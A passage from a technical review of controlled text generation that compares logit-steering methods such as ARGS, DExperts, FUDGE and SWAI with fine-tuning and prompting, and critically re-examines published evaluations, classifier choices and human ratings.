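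The steering methods need tuning as well, and the best steering strength for ARGS, w, varies between experiments. Shen and colleagues used w = 1.5 on HH-RLHF but only 0.4 when ARGS steered the Tulu 2 models, because higher values produced incoherent text. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses 1.0 on HH-RLHF and 0.5 on four other tests, with 25 candidates instead of ten. One reason is that reward models score on different scales. If one model's scores for the candidates range over ten points and another's over two, the same w gives the first model five times as much influence. Copying w from the original paper can therefore handicap ARGS as badly as a poor learning rate handicaps DPO.

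### Steering too hard

Reward models make mistakes, so a method that searches for high scores also finds texts whose scores are too high. Token-by-token steering creates many opportunities for this. With ten candidates per step, ARGS uses its reward model 1,280 times to generate a 128-token reply, choosing the candidate with the highest total score at each step. Best-of-10 uses it only ten times, on complete replies.

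Stronger steering eventually stops working. Khanov and colleagues found that the average reward rose with the steering weight w up to a point and then fell, while replies became less related to their prompts. Rashid and colleagues saw the same on summaries. With ten candidates, PARGS's average reward fell from 3.88 at a steering strength of 2.0 to 2.65 at 2.5. LLMdoctor's win rate also fell once its strength was well above 0.8.

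In the ARGS experiment, the final score fell even though the same reward model did both the steering and the scoring. This differs somewhat from the usual over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the text gets worse. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high w favours short-term rewards. Choosing the highest-scoring fragment at every step can then lead to a complete reply that the same model scores badly. A better scorer for fragments might fix this, but it would not fix a reward model that scores complete replies wrongly.

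Shen and colleagues prove that very strong steering also limits the steered model to the guide's ability. When the base model's probabilities are multiplied by an ever higher power of the guide's, the result approaches a model that always picks the guide's most probable token. The proof applies to LLMdoctor too, because it combines the two models with the same formula, although Shen and colleagues present the limit as a flaw in earlier methods that LLMdoctor avoids. The limit need not matter at moderate strength, since the proxy-tuned 70B model solved more arithmetic problems than the small model that guided it.

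Detecting over-optimisation proper requires comparing the reward with a separate judgement of the same texts. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) report both in *Pref-CTRL*, for a related kind of steering. Their method uses gradients from a learned value function to adjust the base model's hidden states, so it is closer to PPLM than to ARGS. They compared it with DPO trained through LoRA adapters, using two base models and 1,000 test prompts from each of two datasets. Three LLM judges compared every reply with the one people preferred in the original data.

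DPO had a higher win rate than Pref-CTRL in ten of the twelve comparisons, including all four judged by GPT-5.1, the newest judge, where it led by 2.2 to 6.6 points. Ashrafi and colleagues were proposing Pref-CTRL, so they had no incentive to make DPO look good. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B, DPO's win rate under GPT-5.1 was 81.2% and Pref-CTRL's was 74.6%, yet Pref-CTRL had the higher average reward (−5.29 against −5.59). That could be a sign of over-optimisation, but it could also be the expected result of training, because Pref-CTRL learned partly from the reward model that computed this average, while DPO learned only from people's choices.

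Two versions of the steering method give a cleaner comparison, because both learned from that reward model. Ashrafi and colleagues added a training term that pushes the scores of preferred and rejected replies further apart. On the same dataset and base model, the average reward rose slightly, from −5.41 to −5.36, but the win rate fell with all three judges, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The researchers suggest the extra term can cause over-optimisation. When they added a second term, which keeps the scores of generated replies close to those of preferred ones, both the reward and the win rates rose above their original levels.

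## Retesting twelve systems under equal conditions

Most of the comparisons so far came from researchers who were proposing one of the methods and also chose the prompts, settings and classifier. Lorandi and Belz (2025) tested no system of their own in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. They reran 12 existing systems on the same prompts and scored them all with the same classifiers. Many results differed substantially from the published ones, although the largest difference probably comes from a wrong setting in the rerun.

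### Choosing and running the systems

In September 2023, Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing papers, for phrases such as "controlled text generation". They found 380 papers, of which 110 proposed a new method. Forty-four of these controlled sentiment, topic or the use of given keywords, but only ten had both code and trained models available. They excluded two of the ten because their topics didn't match the others. They then added two systems that often serve as baselines and two chat models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct, which received the attribute as a written request. All 12 systems date from 2023 or earlier.

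The prompts came from four sources: 35 short openings from the PPLM experiments, 5,000 neutral web openings that Liu and colleagues had collected for DExperts, 1,571 items from a story-completion test and 625 captions. Each system wrote one text for every combination of prompt, attribute value and random seed, using three seeds. For sentiment, this comes to 43,386 texts per system, enough to make sampling error negligible. The averages weight each source by its size, so the DExperts prompts account for 69% of the result.

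Lorandi and Belz also removed control codes and instructions from all outputs before scoring. But they kept the settings each system's developers had recommended, which left some conditions unequal. DExperts could generate up to 20 tokens, PPLM 50 and GeDi 100. PPLM ran on GPT-2 Medium, DExperts on GPT-2 Large and GeDi on GPT-2 XL. The scores therefore reflect complete systems as released, and a difference between two systems may come from the base model or text length instead of the control method.

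### Measuring control, variety and fluency

Control effectiveness is the share of texts that a classifier labels as having the requested attribute. For sentiment and topic, Lorandi and Belz computed it with three classifiers and averaged the results.

Distinct-n measures variety:

Distinct-n = (number of different sequences of n tokens) / (number of all sequences of n tokens).

The sentence "the film was long and the film was dull" has nine words, six of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 0.67. It has eight pairs of neighbouring words, six of them different, so its Distinct-2 is 0.75. Both scores tend to fall as texts get longer, because words like "the" and "was" repeat. A system limited to 20 tokens therefore has an advantage over one that writes 100.

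Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency. For a text S of |S| tokens, to which a separate language model gives the probability p(S), it is

PPL(S) = exp(−(1/|S|) × ln p(S)).

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Lower is better, so perplexity penalises rare words even where they fit. SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for this by subtracting how unlikely the words are on their own:

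SLOR(S) = (1/|S|) × (ln p(S) − ln u(S)).

Here u(S) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without any context, and a higher SLOR is better. Suppose each token of a plain text has a probability of 0.1 in context and 0.01 without it, while each token of a more unusual text has a probability of 0.02 in context and 0.0001 without it. The plain text has the better perplexity (10 versus 50), but the unusual text has the better SLOR (5.3 versus 2.3), because context makes its tokens 200 times as likely, compared with ten times for the plain text.

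### Scores for sentiment, topic and both together

The best-scoring system, Prior CTG, uses prefix-tuning, which trains vectors placed ahead of the text. Lorandi and Belz class it as fine-tuning, although it is much lighter than retraining a whole network. DisCup also trains vectors of this kind. BOLT and CAT-PAW steer the logits. BOLT learns numbers to add to them for each text, and CAT-PAW varies the steering strength from token to token. CTRL is a language model trained from scratch to follow control codes, and Multi CTG is a relative of Prior CTG designed for several attributes at once.

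The table gives average control effectiveness for sentiment and topic. The last column is the share of texts with both requested attributes. A system that ignored the requested attributes would score about 50% on sentiment, 25% on topic and 12.5% on both together.

| System | Method | Sentiment | Topic | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior CTG | Prefix-tuning | 92.6% | 84.3% | 53.9% |
| DisCup | Trained prompts | 91.5% | – | – |
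| GeDi | Logit steering | 91.2% | 84.0% | – |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Prompting, no examples | 90.7% | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | Prompting, no examples | 79.8% | 45.9% | 29.3% |
| PPLM | Gradient updates to hidden states | 73.8% | 72.1% | 51.9% |
| BOLT | Logit steering | 63.6% | – | – |
| CAT-PAW | Logit steering | 61.1% | 62.0% | – |
| DExperts | Logit steering | 50.4% | – | – |
| CTRL | Trained from scratch | – | 40.6% | – |
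| Multi CTG | Prefix-tuning | – | – | 12.5% |

GeDi, a logit-steering method from 2020, came within 1.4 points of Prior CTG on sentiment and within 0.3 on topic, though GeDi had the larger base model. By both fluency measures, Prior CTG did better on sentiment and GeDi did better on topic. Neither system learned from readers' preferences. Llama 2 Chat was the only model in the test known to be preference-tuned by its developers, and that tuning was meant to make it a good assistant, not to make it write positive or negative text. The study therefore compares logit steering with one kind of training but not with preference tuning for the same attribute.

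The requested topics were world news, sports, business, and science and technology, but Lorandi and Belz could match only science and technology to topics that PPLM and CAT-PAW offered. The topic scores for these two systems apparently cover only that topic, which was the easiest for every system. PPLM's 51.9% for joint control has the same advantage. Prior CTG had to cover all four topics and still scored two points higher on joint control in Lorandi and Belz's table, although their text says PPLM did best.

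Controlling sentiment and topic together was hard for every system. When Prior CTG had to control both, 85.5% of its texts had the right sentiment and 64.9% had the right topic, but only 53.9% had both. Earlier researchers typically reported the average of the first two figures, here 75.2%, which gives partial credit to a cheerful article that isn't about business, even if the user asked for both.

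Fine-tuning had its clearest advantage in the keyword task, where each text had to include four given words, such as "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield". C BART, a fine-tuned system, included all four in every text. BOLT included at least one in 99% of its texts but all four in only 26.7%. It also took almost five minutes per text, so Lorandi and Belz ran it on just the 35 PPLM prompts. C BART's success may owe more to how it writes than to fine-tuning. It revises a text by inserting and replacing words, while a model that writes from left to right has to find a natural place for each keyword before the text ends.

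### Different measures, different winners

With so many texts per system, the small gap between Prior CTG and GeDi is unlikely to be chance, but it depends on the choice of classifier. T5 classified 97.6% of GeDi's texts as having the requested sentiment, DistilBERT 95.0%, and DeBERTa only 81.0%. Prior CTG scored between 92.3% and 92.8% with all three. GeDi would have led by almost five points if T5 had been the only classifier, and trailed by 11 if DeBERTa had been.

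Lorandi and Belz checked the classifiers on labelled Yelp reviews. T5 classified 95.2% correctly and DeBERTa 85.7%, even though DeBERTa was the only one of the three trained on Yelp reviews. DeBERTa's precision and recall suggest that it rarely mistook a negative review for a positive one but missed about 27% of the positive reviews. This may explain GeDi's low score, because GeDi was nearly perfect when asked for negative text but less consistent when asked for positive text. DeBERTa also came from the researchers who developed Prior CTG, but this did not necessarily favour their system, since the topic classifier from the same source gave Prior CTG its lowest topic score.

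Combining the classifiers differently also changes the winner. Under a majority vote, where a text counts as a success if at least two of the three classifiers classify it as one, GeDi rises to first place with 97.4% and Prior CTG falls to third with 92.4%. Lorandi and Belz preferred the average because DeBERTa disagreed most with the other two and a majority vote would usually overrule it. Whether the average is fairer depends on whether DeBERTa is right when it disagrees or simply makes more mistakes, and only human labels for the same texts could settle that.

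Perplexity and SLOR also rank the systems differently, but mainly because of the chat models. On sentiment, Falcon without examples ranked 11th of 13 entries by perplexity (1,911) but fifth by SLOR (12.7). Lower perplexity is better, so full agreement between the two measures would give a correlation of −1. The correlation was −0.07 across all the entries and −0.98 without the chat models. Lorandi and Belz suggest that perplexity may penalise good but less common writing.

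Another possible cause is a few extreme texts. Perplexity is an exponential, so if 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 20,000, the average is about 220. SLOR uses logarithms, which limits the effect of such a text. Liu and colleagues found this problem in their sentiment tests, where PPLM's average perplexity of 142 came from occasional texts with extremely high values. The median would show whether a system produces bad text usually or only occasionally.

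### Why DExperts scored at chance

Lorandi and Belz could compare their results for six systems with published scores on the same prompts. Each published score came from a single classifier, so the differences reflect both the new run and the new measure.

| System and attribute | Published | Rerun | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% | −44.9 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% | +27.4 |
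| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% | −15.2 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% | +13.2 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% | −8.1 |
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% | −8.1 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% | +3.4 |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% | −2.1 |

The drop for DExperts stands out. Its steering strength, α, sets how much the two guides change the base model's logits, so at α = 0 the guides have no effect. Lorandi and Belz say they used the settings in the original papers, but they list α = 0.0 for DExperts. Liu and colleagues had used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text.

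Without steering, the expected score is exactly 50%, because half of the requests were for positive text and half for negative. If a model ignores the request and writes positive text 70% of the time, it succeeds on 70% of the positive requests and 30% of the negative ones, which averages to 50%. Any other share of positive text gives the same average. DExperts scored 50.5%, 50.3% and 50.4% with the three classifiers. A method that worked, but badly, would be unlikely to score so close to 50% with all three.

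Earlier evidence also suggests that DExperts works. When Liu and colleagues used it to steer towards negative text on the same neutral prompts, only 3.8% of the continuations were positive, compared with 94.5% when they steered towards positive text and 50.0% for unsteered GPT-2. When the task was to continue a positive opening in a negative tone, human raters chose DExperts over GPT-2 and three other systems in 62% to 78% of comparisons. So if Lorandi and Belz ran the setting they list, their score for DExperts is actually a score for GPT-2 Large.

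Multi CTG produced the right sentiment 50.1% of the time, the right topic 24.9% and both 12.5%, which again matches a system that never received its instructions. Its listed settings contain no obvious error, but these scores are too close to chance to count as evidence about the method.

Lorandi and Belz report a correlation of only 0.31 between the published and rerun scores, and they warn that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do. The correlation is weak mainly because of DExperts. Without it, the correlation over the remaining seven pairs is about 0.74. The published scores still differ from the rerun by up to 27 points, so the warning has some support.

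Mistakes can occur on either side of such a comparison. In *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) had earlier found that rerunning an evaluation does not always give the same results, even with the original code and models, and can reveal errors in the original work. A simple safeguard is to include the unsteered base model in every test. If Lorandi and Belz had included GPT-2 Large, its score would have been almost identical to that of DExperts, and the problem would have been easy to spot.

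### When classifiers see a difference and raters don't

All of Lorandi and Belz's measures are automatic, and they acknowledge that these may miss qualities such as coherence and creativity. An earlier experiment shows how far a sentiment classifier and human raters can differ. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, introduced CriticControl, a logit-steering method that resembles FUDGE but learns from the base model's own writing. The base model completes a prompt, a reward model scores the finished text, and a small network called the critic learns to predict that score from the unfinished text. During generation, CriticControl takes the ten most likely tokens and multiplies each one's probability by

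V(s + a) / V(s),

where V is the critic's prediction, s the text so far and a the candidate token. If the critic puts the chance of a positive review at 0.5 now and 0.75 after the candidate, the candidate's probability rises by half.

Kim and colleagues tested CriticControl on GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned on film reviews, aiming to make every generated review positive. They also trained the same model with PPO, using the same reward model. A sentiment classifier classified 57% of the unsteered model's reviews as positive, 84% of GeDi's, 90% of CriticControl's and 94% of the PPO model's.

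Three human raters compared each of 200 pairs of texts. The majority judged CriticControl's text more positive than GeDi's in 35% of pairs, less positive in 35%, and equally positive in 30%. Kim and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to choose the more positive of two positive texts. The sample was also too small to detect the classifier's six-point gap, since the standard error of the difference between the two shares is about six points. The tie is therefore compatible with the classifier's scores but doesn't confirm them.

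The comparison with the unsteered model is harder to reconcile with the classifier's results. If the classifier was right, only CriticControl's text should have been positive in about 39% of pairs, and only the unsteered text in about 6%. That would give CriticControl a 33-point lead, which pairs with two positive texts would not change if raters chose between them at random. The raters gave CriticControl a lead of only five points, 41% to 36%, which is within the margin of error.

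Part of the explanation may be that the classifier was not independent of the systems it scored. Kim and colleagues describe both the reward model and the classifier as DistilBERT fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, so they may be the same model or closely related. CriticControl and PPO would then have been trained to score well on this classifier, even where it was wrong. GeDi was trained on labelled reviews and did not have this advantage. Kim and colleagues did not have raters compare CriticControl with the PPO model, so the only evidence for fine-tuning's four-point lead is this classifier's scores.

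### A fair test against a fine-tuned generator

To test whether a generator tuned on readers' choices writes more exciting stories than logit steering, a researcher should start both methods from the same base model and train them on the same pairs of stories, so that both have the same target. The comparison of CriticControl with PPO came close to this, because both used the same base model and reward model. In the new test, the reward model would learn from the readers' choices, and both PPO and the steering method would use it. DPO could learn from the choices directly.

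The researcher then has to tune both methods. DExperts with α = 0 is an extreme case of a badly set baseline, and some of the DPO models in the reward-guided decoding experiments may also have been poorly tuned. It is reasonable to give each method the same amount of computing for trying out settings, and to choose the settings on prompts that don't appear in the final test. Recommended settings aren't enough, because they suit the base model and attribute that the original developers used.

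Comparing methods at a single setting can still be misleading, since one may be better under gentle steering and the other under strong steering. Liu and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts and plotted sentiment against perplexity. They chose ±3.2 because stronger steering reduced fluency more for a smaller gain in sentiment. For a fine-tuned generator, you can produce the corresponding curve by training with several values of β, the weight of the KL penalty, or by mixing the logits of the tuned and untuned models.

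The two curves need a common scale, because α = 2 and β = 0.1 are not directly comparable. Mudgal and colleagues used the KL divergence from the base model, which is simple to estimate for logit steering. At every step, the software has the chosen token's probability before and after steering, so it can sum the differences in log probability over each text and average the totals. For a tuned generator, the researcher runs the base model over the finished texts to get its probabilities. Readers can then compare stories from the two methods at equal divergence.

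Text length affects nearly every measure. Lorandi and Belz's length limits ranged from 20 to 256 tokens, and Distinct-n favours shorter texts. Divergence over a whole text usually grows with each token, so longer stories will seem to diverge more. Judges may also prefer longer answers, which is why Shen and colleagues used length-controlled win rates in one of their experiments. For stories, the researcher could set the same target length for both methods and compare only pairs of similar length. Cutting every story off after a fixed number of tokens would be worse, because many exciting stories depend on their endings.

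The reward model that steers or trains a system should not also judge it, because its errors would then count as successes. An automatic judge trained on different data would be better, and several would be better still, given how far the three classifiers disagreed about GeDi. But these judges may share the reward model's mistakes, so the main result should come from human readers. If readers call 30% of pairs ties, as in the comparison of CriticControl and GeDi, it takes almost 800 independent pairs for a six-point lead to reach twice its standard error, and Kim and colleagues had only 200.

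The researcher should also report how much time and memory each method needs for training and for generation. In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment test, Prior CTG took 0.35 seconds per text, GeDi 2.84 and PPLM 37.42. PPLM used the least memory, at 1.5 GB, compared with 6.6 GB for Prior CTG and 9.4 GB for GeDi. The GeDi figure includes a topic guide that it doesn't need for sentiment. These systems wrote texts of different lengths on different base models, and Lorandi and Belz did not measure the time or memory used in training, so the figures cannot show which approach needs less overall. The total time also depends on how much text the user needs. If fine-tuning takes ten hours longer than training a guide but saves 2.5 seconds per story on the same hardware, it takes less total time only after 14,400 stories.

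## Prompting against logit steering on style

Someone who wants a more exciting story can ask the model for one. A prompt requires no labelled texts, guide model or access to the logits, so a steering method that cannot outperform it has little practical use. Prompting was a weak alternative in the GPT-2 experiments because GPT-2 continues text and seldom follows requests. It became a strong one with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with suitable responses.

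Two studies have compared prompts with logit steering on style, with opposite results. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024), crowd workers rated prompted text as more exciting than steered text. An and colleagues found that SWAI, which adds a fixed bonus to the logits of certain tokens, produced the requested reading level more than twice as often as a prompt.

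### Human ratings of excitement, sensationalism and irony

Ashok and Póczos compiled ConGenBench, a collection of tasks, and tested nine ways of producing text on part of it. Each method continued short stories from their first four sentences for the excitement task and news articles from their openings for the sensationalism task. MistralInstruct 7B, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, wrote everything except the human versions, which one of the researchers wrote.

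The zero-shot prompt was an instruction to continue the text and "Make the output exciting", with no examples or definition of "exciting". The few-shot prompt added two examples written by a researcher. As printed in the paper's appendix, the few-shot instruction omits the word "exciting", so the examples alone may have conveyed the style.

The training data for the steering methods came from MistralInstruct, which generated continuations of up to 10,000 training prompts. GPT-3.5 labelled each continuation true or false for the question "is the text exciting as opposed to boring?" A classifier then learned from these labelled continuations, which were ideal training data for FUDGE because the base model had generated them.

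NeuroLogic decoding, a method from 2022, uses the same kind of classifier but has the base model write out the most likely continuation of each candidate token before the classifier scores the text. The method multiplies the candidate's probability by this score, as FUDGE does. The classifier needs no training on prefixes, but its score reflects only one of the possible continuations. Suppose 30% of the continuations of "The film was long" express excitement, but the most likely one is a complaint. NeuroLogic gives "long" a score near zero, while a perfect FUDGE classifier would give it 0.3.

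For each task, Ashok and Póczos used 50 prompts and one text per method. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each text from 1 to 10, and the table gives the averages. Reranking is best-of-N with the classifier's scores, and Air-Decoding is a variant of DExperts.

| Method | Excitement | Sensationalism | Irony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.55 | 7.04 | 7.18 |
| Zero-shot prompting | 7.53 | 7.20 | 7.65 |
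| Human writer | 7.44 | 7.24 | 7.91 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.03 | 6.93 | – |
| FUDGE | 6.97 | 7.18 | – |
| DExperts | 6.84 | 6.91 | – |
| Unsteered | 6.76 | 7.08 | 6.92 |
| Reranking | 6.75 | 6.75 | 7.12 |
| Air-Decoding | 6.72 | 6.49 | – |

On excitement, the human writer scored 0.68 points above the unsteered model. NeuroLogic closed 40% of that gap, FUDGE 31% and DExperts 12%, while both prompts scored slightly above the human writer. The human score comes from one person, so this doesn't mean the model writes more exciting stories than people do. Ashok and Póczos warn against treating that score as the best a human could achieve.

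It is hard to tell how many of these differences are real. Ashok and Póczos report an average standard deviation of 0.46 for excitement, without specifying whether it measures variation between texts or between raters. If it measures variation between the texts' average ratings, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 0.09, and the 0.52-point gap between few-shot prompting and NeuroLogic is far larger than chance would produce. But ratings on a ten-point scale often vary more than that. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error would be 0.3, so the same gap would be less than two standard errors and FUDGE's gain of 0.21 over unsteered text could easily be due to chance. The consistency of the prompts' lead is better evidence that it is real. Both prompts beat all four steering methods on excitement and topic, and they beat FUDGE and NeuroLogic on sentiment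 and toxicity with the same model.

FUDGE nearly matched zero-shot prompting on sensationalism, scoring 7.18 against 7.20. However, unsteered text already scored 7.08 and the human writer only 7.24, so the test could show little difference between methods. Few-shot prompting did slightly worse than no prompting.

For irony, each system had to write a two-sentence story from a premise. FUDGE took 14 hours to write five stories, and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours, so Ashok and Póczos dropped both and collected no irony ratings for any steering method. The delay probably had more to do with their implementation and hardware than with FUDGE itself, since Jin and colleagues used FUDGE in a live chatbot. With the few-shot prompt, the model often wrote a good ironic story but then made up another premise and kept writing. The researchers left the extra text in, which lowered the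 prompt's scores.

The labels used for steering may also have been a poor measure of excitement. Reranking applies the classifier only to finished texts, so it avoids the difficulty of judging fragments. If the classifier's scores had matched the workers' sense of excitement, choosing the highest-scoring of several texts should have raised the ratings, but reranked stories were rated 6.75 and unsteered ones 6.76. The candidates may have been too similar for the choice to matter. Still, the result suggests that GPT-3.5's true-or-false labels captured little of what the workers found exciting, in which case better steering towards those labels would not have helped much.

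The settings were also poorly suited to the excitement task. Ashok and Póczos chose them on the sentiment task, where one researcher scored five sample texts by hand for each combination of settings. They report no search for the steering strength that works best for excitement.

The steered and prompted stories came from the same weights, but the prompt worked only because Mistral's developers had fine-tuned those weights to follow requests. So the experiment compares a steering signal built for one attribute with a prompt plus general fine-tuning. Instruction tuning alone did little for steering. On positive sentiment, FUDGE scored 7.63 with the base version of Mistral and 7.49 with the instruction-tuned version, while zero-shot prompting scored 8.11.

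### SWAI: a bonus for typical words

SWAI (Statistical Writing style Aligned Inference) uses word counts from a labelled corpus, such as news articles rewritten for language learners at elementary, intermediate and advanced levels. It needs neither a classifier nor a guide model.

For each token, let c be its count in the texts with the target attribute and c′ its count in all the others. N and N′ are the total numbers of tokens in the two groups. An and colleagues first add 1% of the token's overall count to both c and c′, and adjust the totals to match, so that no count is zero. They then compare the token's odds in the two groups:

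d = ln[c / (N − c)] − ln[c′ / (N′ − c′)].

A positive d means that the token is more common in the target texts. Because rare tokens can get a large d by accident, the final score divides d by its estimated standard error:

score = d / √(1/c + 1/c′).

Suppose "people" appears 900 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 600 times in 200,000 tokens of harder text. Its d is about 1.08 and its score is about 21. A word that appears nine times in the elementary text and six times in the harder text has nearly the same d, but its score is only about 2.

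These scores go into a table before generation starts. At each step, SWAI does the following:

1. The base model scores its vocabulary, and SWAI keeps the 100 most likely tokens.
2. SWAI ranks these candidates by their scores in the table and marks the top 50 as favoured.
3. It adds a fixed bonus, 1.5 in the main experiments, to the logit of every favoured token.
4. It samples the next token from the softmax of the new logits.

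The bonus multiplies a token's weight in the softmax by about 4.5. This raises the total probability of the favoured half of the candidates from 10% to 33%, for example, or from 50% to 82%. Unlike FUDGE, SWAI does not predict how the text will end, so "long" has the same score after "The film was" as after "The train was".

Such a crude signal can work because some attributes depend heavily on particular tokens. In the table for elementary text, "people" ranks first and the full stop second. For advanced text, the comma ranks fifth. A bonus for full stops shortens sentences, and short sentences are much of what makes a text easy to read. The top tokens for politeness include "Thanks", "please" and "Would".

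### How much SWAI's scores show

An and colleagues tested SWAI on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the reading-level task, the model rewrote an article at one of the three levels. In the politeness task, it produced a polite, neutral or impolite request. GPT-4o judged which of the three classes each text belonged to, and accuracy is the share of texts it assigned to the intended class. The table gives the results for the 8B model.

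| Method | Reading level, accuracy | Reading level, perplexity | Politeness, accuracy | Politeness, perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 37.1% | 11.99 | 56.7% | 18.58 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.88 | 22.1% | 51.97 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.12 | 68.8% | 15.62 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.88 | 77.2% | 25.92 |

SWAI outperformed prompting by a large margin on both tasks. It also had the lowest perplexity, a measure of fluency, on reading level, but its polite and impolite requests had higher perplexity than those from prompting or DExperts.

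The baselines were probably tested on small samples, since all the prompting percentages for the two models correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 97, and all those for GeDi and DExperts to whole numbers out of 77. With samples of that size, each baseline's accuracy has a standard error of about five points. SWAI's advantage over prompting is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain its 8.4-point lead over DExperts on politeness.

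The DExperts result for reading level may not be valid. With both Llama models, its precision averaged over the three levels is exactly 33.33% and its agreement beyond chance is exactly zero. Both values would result if every text had the same target level, because precision would then be 100% for that level and zero for the other two.

An and colleagues also varied the bonus on the reading-level task. Accuracy rose from 64.7% with a bonus of 1.0 to 84.5% with 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. They attribute the fall to tokens that are typical of the reading level but do not fit the context. They conclude that the bonus needs no delicate tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the 20-point difference between 1.0 and 1.5. The headline score is the best result of this sweep, so it may be slightly too high, but even the weakest setting with a published score did far better than the prompt.

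In a rewriting task, a model can succeed by copying the source article if it is already at the requested level. To find out where SWAI's accuracy came from, An and colleagues corrupted the score table and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 points on reading level and 25 to 36 on politeness. When they used the advanced table to steer towards elementary text, accuracy for that level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Neither change would have lowered accuracy that came from copying, so the table must account for most of the effect. SWAI also reached 78.1% accuracy when the model continued from one or two sentences instead of rewriting an article.

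In the toxicity test, recall is the share of requests for toxic text that produced output GPT-4o judged toxic. It was 0.5% with a prompt and 38.5% with SWAI. DExperts' published recall is higher, at 58.3%, but was apparently calculated differently. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so that recall and DExperts' published precision of 72.2% should give an F1 of 0.645. The published F1 is 0.585, which fits an average over toxic and nontoxic requests, whereas SWAI's F1 fits toxic requests alone. Averaged over both kinds of request, SWAI's recall would be about 69%, so the published figures are not evidence that DExperts was better.

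GPT-4o's judging instructions may also have helped SWAI. They list thanks, greetings and "please" as signs of politeness, and short sentences and simple connecting words as signs of elementary prose. SWAI's table favours many of the same tokens, so a text can score well without being good. One elementary example in the paper is simple enough for a learner but contradicts itself, saying that rainforests exist outside Africa and then that there are others "in other parts of Africa".

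### A similar method that failed

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, also steered with word counts, but found that both prompting and fine-tuning worked better. The method uses an n-gram model, which records how often each token follows the previous one or two tokens in a corpus, along with how common it is overall. The steered logit of a token v is

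z(v) + λ × Σ wₙ ln Pₙ(v | context),

where Pₙ is the n-gram probability for sequences of length n, the weights wₙ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for lengths one to three, and λ is the steering strength.

Ahmed tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts as the target styles. The measure of style was perplexity under the n-gram model. Steering improved it at only one setting, by 24.7% for *Don Quixote* with λ = 0.1, and stronger steering eventually turned the text to gibberish. Asking TinyLlama to write like Cervantes improved perplexity by 76.7%.

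The formula may be the cause. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and Ahmed changes only the logits of tokens that appear in the n-gram tables for the current context. Tokens typical of the corpus therefore lose probability, while tokens absent from the tables lose none. With λ = 1, a token with n-gram probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three lengths falls to 30% of its original weight, while a token that never occurs in *Don Quixote* keeps its full weight. The results fit this explanation. With the headline corpus, the share of generated tokens that were among its 5,000 most common fell from 83% without steering to 45% at λ = 0.9. If the code follows the published formula, the experiment steered away from each style, so it is poor evidence against word statistics in general.

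The comparison with fine-tuning is also doubtful. Training with LoRA on the headlines improved the style measure by 93.3% and cut perplexity under TinyLlama from 43.4 to about 1.4. This means TinyLlama gave each token an average probability of around 72%, which is rare for ordinary prose, so the fine-tuned model may have repeated itself. Ahmed tested LoRA only on headlines and the prompt only on *Don Quixote*, and had no human readers judge the texts.

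### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of model explains much of the disagreement. An and colleagues prompted base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Their prompt told Llama that it was a writing assistant and asked for an elementary, intermediate or advanced version of an article. Its accuracy of 37.1% was barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and it hardly changed how often the model used words typical of each level. SWAI therefore beat a prompt that had little effect. Ashok and Póczos prompted only instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions, and found that prompting beat FUDGE.

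In a more recent test, *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prompted the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write like a person aged 6, 12, 18 or 25 and measured the result with a readability formula based on word and sentence length. With the prompt alone, the text missed the target by 1.66 school grades on average. The two tests use different scales, but the instruction-tuned model clearly responded to the prompt, so SWAI's 47-point lead would probably shrink against such a model.

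The studies also tested different attributes. Reading level and politeness depend largely on word choice, whereas excitement and irony depend more on what happens in a story and how its parts fit together. A table of word scores is of little help with those two qualities, and An and colleagues did not test SWAI on either. Crowd workers gave their own impressions in one study, while GPT-4o followed a checklist of cues in the other. An and colleagues also chose SWAI's steering strength through a sweep on one of the tasks it was scored on, while the steering methods in ConGenBench used settings chosen for sentiment.

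Even so, logit steering can outperform prompting an instruction-tuned model when the attribute is reading level. FUDGE did so in Jin and colleagues' study with six learners of Japanese.

### Steering the effect of the prompt

None of the nine methods in ConGenBench combines a prompt with steering, although nothing prevents it. Dong and colleagues do so by using logits to amplify the prompt's own effect. They run one instruction-tuned model twice at every step, once with the desired system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The steered logits are

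z(prompt) + α × (z(prompt) − z(default)).

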